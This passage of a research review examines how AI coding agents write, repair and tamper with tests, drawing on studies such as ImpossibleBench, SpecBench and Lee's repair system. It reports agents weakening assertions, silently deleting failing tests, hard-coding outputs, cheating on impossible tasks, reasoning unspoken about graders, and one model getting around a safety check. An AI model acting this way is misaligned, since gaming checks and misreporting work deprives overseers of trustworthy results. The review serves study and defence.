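The results on unusual inputs probably contain another error. The study reports that neither group ever tested a negative number. Its analysis program searched for -1 as a single constant, but Python's parser represents -1 as a minus sign applied to 1, so the search could not have found any negative numbers. The finding that agents try more zeros and empty values is plausible and fits the high scores for unusual cases in Pasternak and colleagues' experiment, but I would not rely on the exact size of the difference.

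### Temporary tests that agents write while fixing bugs

Agents also write tests as scratch work, to see how a program behaves while they repair it. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied this in 5,000 recorded runs. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and requests from open-source Python projects that uses existing tests to check whether the agent has solved the problem.

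Chen and colleagues counted the assertions and print statements in the temporary test files. A print statement displays a value without checking it. Prints outnumbered assertions in all five models with enough test files to analyse. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged about 20 prints and 5 assertions on the tasks it solved.

When an agent checks code with a print statement, its model reads the printed value and decides whether it looks right. This can be a good way to investigate a bug, but it leaves no expected result that a colleague could review or a server could check after the next change.

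The researchers then changed the instructions for four models and repeated the 500 tasks.

| Model | Instruction | Tasks solved before | Tasks solved after | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write new tests | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write new tests | 371 | 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no new tests | 317 | 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no new tests | 300 | 291 | −32.9% |

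None of the differences in solved tasks is statistically significant, but that doesn't show the tests were useless. For Kimi K2 Thinking, the 95% interval runs from about 32 fewer solved tasks to 6 more. The models could still run the projects' existing tests, and they didn't always follow the new instruction. Each model ran only once under each instruction, and all four models are about a year old.

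The experiment gives a reason not to treat the number of tests as a sign of careful work. Before the instructions changed, GPT-5.2 created new test files in 2.4% of tasks and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking created them in 97.6% and solved 63.4%.

### How good scores and wrong expected results can coexist

Leith's results seem to conflict with those of Charoosaei and colleagues because the two studies measured different things. Charoosaei and colleagues found that 8% to 17% of the tests an agent wrote for faulty changes required the faulty behaviour. Undoing a known fix shows whether a test catches the return of the original fault, but not whether it requires faulty behaviour that nobody has noticed.

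Suppose an agent writes the discount function with the > mistake and, in the same commit, adds a test asserting that a $100 order costs $100. Here is how that test compares with a correct one added later with the fix.

| Check | Correct test: $100 order costs $90 | Fault-enforcing test: $100 order costs $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Run it on the code it came with | Passes | Passes |
| Undo the commit it came with | Fails, so it counts as effective | Fails because the function is gone, so it counts as effective |
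| Swap > and >= in the code | Fails, so it catches the mutant | Fails, so it catches the mutant |
| Measure coverage | Runs the comparison | Runs the comparison |
| Compare it with the shop's rule | Agrees | Disagrees |

Only the last check distinguishes between the tests, and it requires information from outside the code. In the mutation row, the fault-enforcing test "catches" a mutant that is actually the correct program.

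The same agent can produce both results. Codex beat the human-written suites in Pasternak and colleagues' main experiment. The researchers also examined records of 675 Codex runs and found that 75 (11.1%) kept at least one bad expected result, such as an error copied from the code or an assertion weakened until it no longer checked the intended behaviour.

In one run, a geometry library calculated the area of a circle as 2πr² instead of πr². The agent described the error in its written reasoning, but its final test required the wrong area, 8π instead of 4π for a radius of 2. Its instructions were to leave the product code unchanged and to stop once the whole suite passed, so a correct assertion would have prevented it from finishing. It could have left the assertion out and reported the bug. This is a reason to doubt that stronger models will avoid the problem by recognizing more faults,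 at least while their instructions require every test to pass.

In another run, the agent changed a test's expected result partway through. It first wrote a test requiring a clear error message when inputs were missing, and the code contained a check meant to produce that message. When the program instead crashed later with an unrelated error, the agent rewrote the test to require that error. This is at least one case of a model starting with the right answer and giving it up when the test fails, which Charoosaei and colleagues suspected but could not confirm.

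The percentages also have different denominators. The 11.1% is a share of runs, and Codex wrote an average of 47 tests per project, so the share of bad tests could be far smaller. The 8% to 17% applies only to faulty changes. If, for illustration, one change in 20 were faulty and agents tested it the same way, between 0.4% and 0.8% of all their tests would enforce a faulty change. In Leith's sample of 298 Extractor tests, that would be one or two tests, too few to affect any of the scores. They would also be hard to find, because Extractor has no outside users to report problems.

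None of these studies measured how often people write fault-enforcing tests. Programmers also sometimes copy a function's output into a test or misread requirements. The planted-fault experiments therefore show that agents make this mistake, but not that they make it more often than people. To find out, researchers would have to give agents and people the same faulty code and the same information about what it should do, then count the tests from each that fail once the code is fixed.

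## What happens when an agent repairs a failing test?

A failed test blocks a change until someone resolves the failure, and Google, Meta and Microsoft have all built agents to do this. Such an agent can get the test to pass by repairing the product, updating the test or making the test check less, and the rerun looks the same in all three cases.

### What a failure can mean

The shop's $80 test failed because the discount function returned 72. Either the programmer lowered the threshold by accident or the shop meant to lower it. Tests of whole applications also fail when something breaks in the environment rather than in the code.

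| Cause of the failure | Example | Right response | Wrong edit that also gives a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product is broken | A programmer changed the threshold to $50 by accident | Put 100 back in the code | Change 80 to 72 in the test |
| The test is out of date | The shop lowered the threshold on purpose | Change 80 to 72 in the test | Put 100 back in the code |
| The environment failed | The test database did not start | Restart it and rerun, with no edit | Remove the step that needs the database |

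A test can fail because the product is broken or because the test is outdated. The agent should fix the product in the first case and update the test in the second. But an agent that sees only pass or fail gets the same reward for either edit.

Reruns can identify many environment failures. A second run on identical code can expose a flaky test, and if the test also fails on the code from before the change, the change did not cause the failure. *Catching Developers in the Flow* (Ziftci, Greene and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowAgent, which repairs failing tests at Google before a change is merged and skips tests known to be flaky or already failing. But reruns cannot distinguish a broken product from an outdated test, because in both cases the test passes on the old code and fails on the new. To tell them apart, the agent needs to know what the programmer intended.

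Meta simply asked. Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, generated tests that passed before a change and failed after it, then sent 41 engineers a short message asking whether they had intended the new behaviour. Eight confirmed a bug, and four of those bugs would have caused serious failures. An agent that always blamed the test would have been right about four times in five here, and would have let all eight bugs through. (The tests were new. A failure in a test that has passed for years is probably more often a real fault.)

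Some tools are built on a fixed assumption about whether the test or the code is at fault. *Improving LLM-Driven Test Generation by Learning from Mocking Information* (2026) presents MockMill, a test generator that treats a failing test as wrong and has a model rewrite it until it passes or the attempts run out. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (Maddila, Tait and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's Engineering Agent, which is built on the opposite assumption. It fixes source code, and was evaluated on failures that people had fixed without changing the test files. Both assumptions are reasonable where they apply, since MockMill had only just generated its tests, while Meta's were already part of the shared code.

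FlowAgent may edit either the test or the code under test. Its prompt includes the programmer's description of the change, which is some evidence of what the programmer intended, but also suggests "updating expected values in tests based on log diffs". Three experienced developers judged its fixes for 195 failures and found 131 (67%) correct. FlowAgent shows a fix only after checking that the tests pass, so a pass seems to have been weak evidence that the fix was correct.

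### A repair system observed for 126 days

Lee (2026), in *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair*, followed a system that chose, wrote and repaired its own tests for a large business web application. It consists of five agents in a chain:

1. The Explorer searches the documentation and the live pages for features to test.
2. The Planner turns a feature into a test scenario, or picks an existing test.
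3. The Coder writes the scenario as a Playwright script.
4. The Executor runs the script and saves the result, the error logs and a snapshot of the page.
5. The Self-Correction agent studies a failure with 14 specialized tools, rewrites the script and hands it back to the Executor.

The last two steps repeat until the test passes or the system reaches its retry limit. Lee collected 300 consecutive reports over 126 days. They cover 636 runs of individual tests, of which 204 passed, and fall into ten families of related scenarios.

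| Scenario family | Most repair rounds | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Accessibility | 0 | Passed at the first attempt |
| Basic interaction | 1 | Passed after repair |
| Status transitions | 1 | Passed after repair |
| Tab and refresh | 4 | Passed after repair |
| Detail and refresh | 6 | Passed after repair |
| Advanced features | 5 | Passed, with a weakened assertion |
| Selection and navigation | 7 | Passed, with the failing case deleted |
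| Tab and errors | 0 | Never passed |
| Details and refresh (early) | 0 | Never passed, and the system did not try again |
| Code-generation collapse | 16 | No runnable test in 113 reports |

Seven of the ten families ended in passes, after 3.4 repair rounds on average. (The paper's abstract gives 4.4, but its tables support 3.4.)

Two of the seven got there by checking less. In the advanced-features family, a test required a value to be exactly 5. In the fourth repair round, the agent replaced the first of these lines with the second:

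```typescript
expect(value).toBe(5)
expect(value).toBeTruthy()
```

JavaScript and TypeScript treat every value as "truthy" except zero, false, empty text and a few markers for missing or invalid data. So the new test would pass if the value were 500, 4 or the word "error".

The selection and navigation family had two test cases, and one kept failing. In the seventh round, the agent removed that case from the suite without reporting it. The final report showed the work as completed, with 100% of the remaining tests passing.

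If these two families are not counted as successes, the success rate falls from 70% to 50%. Of the three families that never passed, one never produced a test that could run and the other two had no repair rounds. The agent repaired a working script in only six of the ten families. All six ended in passes, but in two of them the agent had removed or weakened a check. Six families are far too few to estimate how often this happens.

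The study has other limits. It covers one application and one system, and Lee does not name the language model. Lee sorted the reports into families and labelled the failures without a second person checking the labels. The completed runs contained only 13 passing tests in total. The study documents two lost checks but does not show that either one hid a bug. The deleted scenario had a history of pop-ups and page-loading trouble, so its failures may have come from the environment rather than the application.

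Lee's explanation is that the agent had no record of what each test was for and had only the result of the next run to guide it. That fits these two cases, but agents sometimes tamper with tests even when they know the specification, as the next section describes.

### How common are weakened assertions?

Lee's system edited its tests without human review. Milanese and colleagues examined changes that projects had accepted and found little difference between agents and people. In a typical Java project, agent-supported pull requests removed or rewrote at least one assertion in 14.0% of the test methods they modified, compared with 13.9% for other pull requests. The agent-supported pull requests added an assertion more often (23.5% compared with 19.6%).

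Only 0.79% of modified tests in agent-supported pull requests lost all their assertions, compared with 0.49% in other pull requests. These cases were concentrated in a few projects, and some may be harmless, because a programmer can move a check into a helper function, where the researchers' tool did not count it.

These figures can't rule out the kind of edit Lee saw. Changing an exact comparison to a "truthy" one counts as a rewritten assertion, and so does correctly changing 80 to 72. The data also include only merged pull requests, so they omit any weakened test that a reviewer rejected. Milanese and colleagues conclude that they have not shown whether agents weaken existing tests more often than developers do.

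### Tests that need an update but still pass

A change to the product can also leave behind a stale test, which no longer checks the behaviour that changed but still passes, so the agent has no failure to respond to.

Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?*, built a benchmark, TEBench, to measure how well agents find tests affected by a code change. It has 314 tasks from ten open-source Java projects. In each task, the agent receives a project in which a developer has changed the product code but not the tests. It has to find the tests that need updating, update them and add any that are missing. The researchers then compare its choices with what the developer did. The affected tests are of three kinds: breaking tests fail after the change, stale tests still pass but need updating, and missing tests do not exist yet.

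#### An example from jsoup

One task comes from jsoup, a library for reading and writing HTML, the language of web pages. The developer changed 12 lines of code that control how jsoup lays out its output. Previously, if a block began with blank space followed by an element such as a link, jsoup kept that element on the same line. After the change, it puts the element on a new, indented line.

Three existing tests compared the output with text in the old layout, so they failed. A fourth test, `unwrap()`, should have failed too, but it removes line breaks from the output before comparing, so it passed both before and after the change. For example, `<div><a>Sale</a></div>` would look the same to this test if the new layout spread it over three lines.

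| Test | After the change | What the developer did | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three tests of the output | Fail | Updated the expected text | Claude Code, Codex CLI and OpenCode all updated it |
| `unwrap()` | Passes | Made it compare the formatted output directly | No agent changed it |
| A test of the new rule | Does not exist | Added one that covers three kinds of preceding text | Codex CLI added one that covers a single kind |

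Codex CLI's record shows that it missed `unwrap()` because `unwrap()` never failed. The agent read the code change, ran the most obviously related group of tests, fixed the one that failed and added its new test. It then ran the whole suite and fixed two more failures in another part of the project. It stopped once everything passed and the coverage looked adequate. Shang and colleagues call this an "execute-fail-fix" loop.

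The agents' instructions warned that passing tests were not enough, and suggested checking coverage. But coverage couldn't expose this problem, because `unwrap()` runs the new layout code and then removes its effect.

#### Results across the benchmark

Shang and colleagues tested seven combinations of agent and model, including Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex CLI with GPT-5.3 Codex. They scored the search for affected tests by precision, recall and F1. Precision is the share of the tests the agent chose that the developer also chose, and recall is the share of the developer's chosen tests that the agent found. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high. Overall F1 was between 45.7% and 49.4% for all seven combinations. The table gives averages for each kind of test.

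| Kind of test | Tasks that include it | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking | 172 | 53% | 68% | 59.9% |
| Missing | 199 | 64% | 45% | 52.9% |
| Stale | 207 | 31% | 42% | 35.8% |

The agents missed more than half of the stale tests, but they were better at updating stale tests than at finding them. Their updates scored 78.4% on tasks with only stale tests and 84.2% on tasks with only breaking tests. The score combines whether the tests run, what they cover and how closely they resemble the developer's version.

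A simple program that listed every test directly linked to the changed code found 59% of the stale tests, more than any agent did. It also made over 39,000 wrong suggestions across the benchmark, so the list is unusable as it stands, though an agent might be able to start from it and narrow it down.

F1 is a harsh measure because it counts only the developer's edits as correct. When the developer had changed a single test, the agents changed about 3.6 on average, and some of the extra edits may have been worthwhile. The low recall is harder to excuse, because it means the agents missed many tests that the developer thought worth changing.

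### Why another benchmark reports 75%

*TESTEVO-BENCH* (Wang, Wang and Nie, 2026) reports much better results on a similar-sounding task. Gemini CLI succeeded on 74.6% of 509 test updates, also from Java projects, and Claude Code succeeded on 74.4%. Differences between the tasks explain much of the gap.

| | TEBench | TestEvo-Bench (updates) |
|---|---|---|
| Who finds the affected tests? | The agent | The benchmark supplies them |
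| Are there tests that still pass but need updating? | Yes | No, the researchers filtered them out |
| What does the main score measure? | Whether the agent chose the same tests as the developer | Whether the updated test passes on the new code |

TestEvo-Bench, like Codex CLI's loop, starts with a known failure, and its score measures what repair agents do best, which is producing tests that compile and pass. The agents in TEBench also did this well, with average scores between 88% and 99%, counting half marks for tests that compiled but failed. The 75% on TestEvo-Bench is somewhat encouraging for a team that wants help with tests broken by a deliberate change, but it doesn't cover stale tests.

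The successful updates may also include some poor repairs. An update counts as successful if it passes on the new code, so an agent could replace an exact comparison with a check for any "truthy" value and still succeed. Wang and colleagues also measured mutation scores, and found that the successful updates covered 79% of the relevant code but caught only about 45% of the mutants in it. That doesn't prove that the agents weakened any tests, because a few tests rarely catch every mutant.

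In the benchmark's other half, agents write new tests for a change under a stricter rule. Each test must pass on the new code and fail on the old code. Between 17% and 20% of the agents' tests passed on both versions, so they did not detect the change they were written for. Those tests would have counted as successes if they had only needed to pass on the new code.

Both benchmarks used models from the first half of 2026 or earlier. A newer model may be better at working out which passing tests a code change affects, but it would still have to look for those tests without a failure to identify them.

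### How Playwright's healer chooses between a repair and a defect

Whether Playwright's healer returns a passing test or a skipped one depends on its instruction file, *playwright-test-healer*, which Playwright installs in the user's project.

The healer can examine the page, the browser's error messages and its network traffic to find the cause of a failure. The instructions list four kinds of cause, but not faults in the application. The four are changed page elements, timing problems, trouble with data or the test environment, and changes to the application that broke the test's assumptions.

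Next, the healer edits the test. It may change how the test finds a button or how long it waits, and may also fix "assertions and expected values".

Playwright's healer agent reports a defect only if the error persists and it has high confidence that the test is correct. It then marks the test `test.fixme()`, which makes Playwright skip it, and reports the defect in a comment describing what happens instead of the expected behaviour. The healer may not ask the user anything, and is instructed to "do the most reasonable thing possible to pass the test".

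Suppose a browser test at the shop expects an $80 order to cost $80, but the page shows $72. The healer can see the $72 and can search the project's files, where a written test plan might contain the old rule, but its instructions don't direct it to look there. The instructions do allow it to change the expected value to $72, which would make the test pass. Whether it does so depends on how confident the model is in the original test, so the result could vary between models.

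debbie.codes' *Fixing Failing Tests Automatically with Playwright's New Healer Agent* describes a run in which the healer's choices looked sensible. The healer found nine failing tests. One failed because a text box on the page had been replaced with a different kind of field, so the healer updated the test to match. Another failed because the application couldn't reach its server, so the healer marked it with `test.fixme()` and noted a likely backend problem. The run ended with 104 tests passing and 3 skipped.

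One repair in that run is harder to judge. A test expected a heading that matched a certain pattern, the healer found two headings on the page, and it loosened the pattern until the test passed. This was a good repair if the second heading belonged there, but it hid a mistake if not. The account does not mention anyone checking whether the heading belonged.

Other designs classify a failure first. According to its documentation, Qodex, a commercial testing product, labels each failure as a real bug, an outdated test or an environment problem, and reports when the evidence is inconclusive. That last option is useful because the evidence often is inconclusive, as the $80 test shows.

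### Lee's rules and what they would cost

Lee proposes five rules for systems that repair their own tests:

1. Check on the live page that an element exists before running a test that uses it.
2. Limit the number of repair rounds, to six or seven on Lee's data, and then pass the failure to a person.
3. Never apply a change to an assertion, or a reduction in the number of tests, until a person has approved it.
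4. Keep environment failures, such as refused connections, away from the repair agent.
5. Check each agent's output before the next agent uses it, so that the system stops if, say, the Coder has produced no code.

Lee drew these proposals from the same 300 reports, and no experiment compares the system with and without the proposed changes. The system already had a retry limit and a list of features to skip because of environment problems, but it still weakened one assertion and deleted one test. A lower retry limit would have been an imprecise fix. A limit of six rounds would have stopped the system before it deleted the test in round seven, but not before it weakened the assertion in round four. A limit of three would have prevented both, but the system would also have given up on two families that it went on to repair properly.

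The third rule addresses the problem directly, but it takes more human effort than the others. Correctly updating an outdated test often means changing an assertion, as it did for all three failing jsoup tests, so the rule would send a large share of routine repairs to a person. A team that has to approve each one may see little benefit from using the agent.

Figures from Milanese and colleagues suggest that a tool that flagged every modified test with a removed or rewritten assertion would flag about one in seven modified tests for review. A tool that flagged only tests that lost all their assertions would flag fewer than one in a hundred, but it would miss the change from 5 to "truthy".

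Reviewers' time is already scarce at large companies. At Google, FlowAgent posted fixes on 295,508 changes. Developers opened the fixes on 22% of these changes and applied a fix on 44% of that 22%. At Meta, engineers reviewed 80% of the Engineering Agent's fixes over three months and accepted about a quarter of all the fixes it produced. Maddila and colleagues report that finding a reviewer with the right expertise was often difficult. A reviewer who doesn't know what the change was for can't classify the failure any better than the agent can.

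Becker and colleagues provide the best evidence that review can be quick. Their engineers needed only a few minutes to dismiss a false alarm, because they had written the change themselves and only had to say whether they had meant it. Automatic checks, some using rules and some using models, had also cut the number of cases that people had to examine by about 70%. A repair agent could work the same way. Instead of giving the shop's programmer a list of edited test files, it would ask only whether an $80 order is now meant to cost $72.

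A program can handle part of the third rule. It can count the tests before and after a repair and detect when an exact comparison becomes a looser one. Lee suggests using both checks to trigger a review. They would have caught the two bad repairs in the study, but somebody who knows the shop's rule would still need to check a change from 80 to 72. None of the five rules would help with a stale test like `unwrap()`, because it never fails and the repair agent never opens it.

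## Do agents aim at the pass instead of working software?

Agents sometimes aim at the pass instead of working software. In experiments, they have altered tests after being explicitly told to leave them alone, and have written code that does nothing except satisfy a check. Training probably explains much of this, because developers commonly reward coding models for passing tests. The repair agent that deleted a failing test case, however, may simply have had no record of what the test was for.

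### How training can teach a model to seek the pass

Developers first train a language model on text and then usually improve it by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, and training makes whatever it did in successful attempts more likely. For programming tasks, developers need an automatic way to determine which attempts succeeded, and tests are an inexpensive one.

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), by the group that builds Alibaba's Qwen models, describes how this works with real pull requests:

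1. A pipeline splits a merged pull request into the fix and the tests that came with it.
2. It returns the project to its state before the fix, and confirms that the tests fail there and pass once the fix is in place.
3. The model receives a description of the problem and edits the project.
4. The tests run on the result, and a pass earns the reward.

The reward depends only on the test results, so training reinforces both repairing the fault and disabling the check. Disabling the check is an example of what researchers call reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that the score's designers did not intend. Test tampering is reward hacking that changes the tests, their expected results or the reporting of results.

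The Qwen Team used an automated review to look for possible shortcuts in Qwen-Turbo's training runs. The model passed the tests in 60.0% of all runs.

| Behaviour | Share of runs | Share of those runs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting code to the visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Altering the program that runs the tests | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Altering tests or expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Looking up a fix outside the project | 7.0% | 61.7% |
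| Retrieving the original solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |

Runs with tampering passed less often than average. The team had already closed some loopholes in the training environment, which may have made tampering less useful. The model may also have tampered mostly on tasks it could not solve. Runs that retrieved the original solution passed more often than average, so training could be expected to strengthen that habit.

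The team then compared training with and without a monitor that penalized such shortcuts, mainly looking up existing fixes. Across three benchmarks, the model trained without the monitor took a shortcut in 37.8% of attempts on average, compared with 1.3% for the model trained with it. During the unmonitored training, the pass rate could stay high even as the share of passes achieved without a shortcut fell sharply. This is good evidence that rewarding passes can teach shortcuts, but the shortcut here was mostly copying answers, so the result may not apply to agents changing tests.

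### Honest errors, fitted code and deliberate tampering

Suppose an agent has to write the shop's discount function, which should take 10% off orders of $100 or more. It can see one test, which requires a $200 order to cost $180. The agent could pass this test with a broken function in any of the following ways.

| Case | What the agent does | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | Writes > instead of >= without noticing the mistake | A test at exactly $100 |
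| Code fitted to the visible tests | Writes a function that gives the right price for $200 and little else | A test at almost any other total |
| Deliberate tampering | Fails the test, then changes the 180 to match, although its reasoning states that 180 is right | A comparison of the test file before and after |

The cases can overlap, because an agent may deliberately fit code to the tests, but they need different responses. A clearer specification may prevent an honest error, but it does little to stop an agent that already understood the rule and broke it.

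The clearest evidence that a model recognized a problem is the reasoning it writes before it acts. In the Codex run on the geometry library, for example, the agent described the wrong formula for a circle's area and then wrote a test that required the wrong area.

An agent's error may be deliberate even if its written reasoning doesn't show it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports on the model's internal activity as well as its words. The model sometimes reasoned about how a grader would judge its work, or how to satisfy the grader against the user's intent, and almost never put this into words. It did so disproportionately in training environments with graders it could exploit, and less in ordinary use. Any count of deliberate tampering based on written reasoning is therefore likely to be too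 low.

### Tests that no correct program can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids much of this guesswork by making tests contradict the specification. An agent can pass these tests only by violating the specification.

They had Claude Sonnet 4 alter the tests of two existing benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems. Each task got two impossible versions. Applied to the discount function, they would look like this:

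- In the one-off version, the test requires a $200 order to cost $190, although the written rule gives $180.
- In the conflicting version, one assertion requires $180 and another requires $190 for the same order.

The conflicting version is the clearer case, since no ordinary function can return two prices for one order. For SWE-bench, the researchers also ran each altered test against the project's accepted fix and against the unchanged code, and removed any test that passed on either. They did not run this check on the LiveCodeBench tasks, which had no standard solutions. The final set had 349 tasks from SWE-bench and 103 from LiveCodeBench, each in both versions.

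The agents had strict instructions to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if they found a flawed test. They could submit up to ten times, and after each attempt they learned which tests had failed.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks. On the conflicting ones, the rates were 54% for GPT-5, 50% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 49% for o3, an OpenAI model from earlier in 2025. GPT-5 cheated on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. One likely reason is that it had no tools in those tasks and could not edit the test file. These results are historical, because all the models are more than a year old.

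Zhong and colleagues sorted the cheating into four kinds. Some agents changed the tests. Others left the tests alone but made comparisons succeed regardless of the values, made the program return different results for identical calls, or made it detect the test's inputs. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder changed the tests in more than 79% of their cheating runs, while GPT-5 and o3 used all four kinds. Agents cheated more on impossible versions of easy tasks than on impossible versions of hard ones, so difficulty alone does not explain the cheating.

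An agent that passes a test in this experiment has broken the specification, but a pass does not always show that it intended to. In one task, an agent had to stop software from relying on outdated setting names, but the altered test required the outdated name to take priority. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that passed the test and justified it as keeping compatibility with older versions. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the model had made up an excuse or misread the task. Programmers sometimes treat a test as a better guide to what a team wants than a loosely written description.

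The rates are also a poor guide to how often agents cheat on tasks that have an honest solution, because the experiment was not designed to measure that. Agents did cheat on some ordinary tasks. When the researchers used a second model to look for cheating on the unaltered benchmarks, most of the flagged runs they read were real cases.

### What developers report about newer models

Anthropic has published results on its own impossible tasks in system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's abilities and risks. These results have been hard to check. Zhong and colleagues note that the card for Claude Opus 4.1 did not explain how the company built or scored the tasks. The card for Claude Opus 4 also contained wrong figures for the tasks, which Anthropic (2025) corrected in September, about three months after publication.

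*Reward Hacking*, a web page that summarizes Anthropic's findings, gives figures for two models from 2026. The figures cover impossible coding problems and impossible computer-use tasks, in which the agent operates a graphical interface.

| Impossible task | Instruction against cheating? | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | No | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding | Yes | 37.5% | 20.0% |
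| Computer use | No | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Computer use | Yes | 31.6% | 3.8% |

These numbers are second-hand and need checking against the original card before anyone relies on them. If they are right, the newer model cheated less in every condition but still cheated on one in five impossible coding problems when told not to. The instruction also seems to have made Opus 4.6 slightly worse at computer use, though that could be chance.

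Anthropic's cards for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 describe what reviewers found in the models' training runs. Neither card lists an evaluation on impossible coding tasks in its contents. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 sometimes chose what to submit by guessing what a hidden test would catch, and sometimes recovered reference solutions left in the environment.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes an automated review of summaries of roughly 1.5 million training episodes. The review found some instances of "editing or deleting tests and checks in order to pass". This confirms that the behaviour still occurs in a model from July 2026, but the card does not give a rate, so it is unclear whether the behaviour has become rarer.

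Anthropic also monitored Opus 5 in use inside the company. In fewer than 0.01% of the monitored completions, the model tried to get around a safety classifier or network restriction to finish a task. In one case, after an automated check wrongly blocked a pull request, an early version of the model worked out what had triggered the check and found a way around it. The 0.01% figure does not measure test tampering, and most of the monitored work probably offered no reason to tamper.

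Anthropic has since released newer models, including Claude Fable 5.1, which the company's *System Card* (2026) of 1 September describes as its most capable. For OpenAI, the best comparable figures come from ImpossibleBench, which did not include a Google model.

### Visible tests against hidden ones

An agent can pass the visible tests without altering them and still leave the rest of a specification unfinished. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 30 large programming tasks, ranging from a small program that reads data files to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines.

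Each agent received a specification and visible tests, most of which checked one feature at a time. The researchers then ran hidden tests that combined the same features. For example, the visible tests for a database might check joining two tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test would do both in one query. The specification required the combinations, so a correct program would pass both sets of tests. The researchers define the reward hacking gap as the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate.

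All the agents came close to a perfect visible score, but their hidden scores varied widely. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 had average gaps of about 43 to 48 percentage points. The gap varied with both the task and the model:

- Larger programs had worse gaps. The 90th percentile, which one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. Size explained only part of the variation, and some small tasks also caused trouble.
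- Weaker models had larger gaps, and even the strongest had some. The paper calls the weaker models "smaller", but it ranked them by their scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, so the result does not show an effect of physical size.

In the most striking case, Codex produced a 2,900-line "C compiler" that looked up stored correct outputs for the visible test programs instead of translating C code into instructions for a computer. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

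Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. A separate search program discarded it and kept Codex's fake, the lookup table, as the final product, because people had set the program to choose the version with the best score on the visible tests.

Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent built features separately that did not work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones because its grouping code could not find columns from a joined table. Zhao and colleagues do not regard this as deliberate, so the name "reward hacking gap" is misleading for much of what it measures, since a conscientious programmer who could not finish the job would also have a gap.

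Adding visible tests for combined features reduced the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9, but increased it by 25 points on the compiler task and hardly changed it on several others. Some of these agents probably could not build the combined features, no matter what the visible tests covered.

Zhao and colleagues also tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written with a well-known public test suite and continuous human supervision. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Most of its failures came from accepting invalid programs instead of reporting an error. The public suite contains only valid programs, so neither the agent nor its supervisors had seen this kind of failure.

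An earlier experiment in the same paper compares how agents using models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic improve a program over many attempts. The first benchmark had 43 tasks in which agents had to make code for graphics chips run faster. The visible score measured a small piece of code on its own, and the hidden score measured a whole system that used it. The second benchmark had ten optimization problems, such as scheduling and packing, in which agents had to find better solutions and some test cases were hidden. The table shows how often an agent improved the visible score without improving the hidden one.

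| Model | Graphics-chip code | Optimization problems |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 70.5% | 55.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 33.3% |

No company's model did best on both. These rates count deliberate shortcuts together with honest work that made little difference to the whole system, so they cannot be compared with the ImpossibleBench rates.

### Security repairs that pass and leave the weakness

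If the tests do not check the property that matters, an honest error can be as hard to detect as tampering. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave 150 security tasks in Python to seven agent systems, all running GPT-4o-mini. The agents had to repair known weaknesses in real projects in 65 of the tasks and write secure versions of insecure code in the rest.

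The researchers first checked that each result was valid code and passed the available functional tests. They then looked for remaining weaknesses with a security scanner and a scoring program, and reviewed each flagged result by hand. In 170 of 1,030 runs, the code passed the functional checks but was insecure. The agent had left out a necessary defence in 48.2% of these cases, introduced a new weakness in 30.6% and added an inadequate defence in 21.2%.

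In one task, the program built a system command from text that an outsider could supply, which could let an attacker run their own commands. The agent limited the length of the text and renamed some variables, but kept the dangerous call. The tests passed because they used only harmless text. In 87 of the 170 cases, the system included a reviewer agent that did not stop the insecure code.

Nothing in these cases indicates that the agents tampered with tests or knew that their repairs had failed. The cases are better evidence of weak tests and a weak model. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and Bai and colleagues chose some tasks to find more failures, so one in six is not an estimate of how often this happens with current agents.

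### Which remedies work, and what they cost

Zhong and colleagues tested several ways to reduce cheating. The table shows results for the conflicting tasks.

| Remedy | Tasks | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | LiveCodeBench | o3 | Over 85% | 33% |
| Stricter instructions | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
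| Stricter instructions | SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| A way to stop and ask for a person | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| A way to stop and ask for a person | SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |

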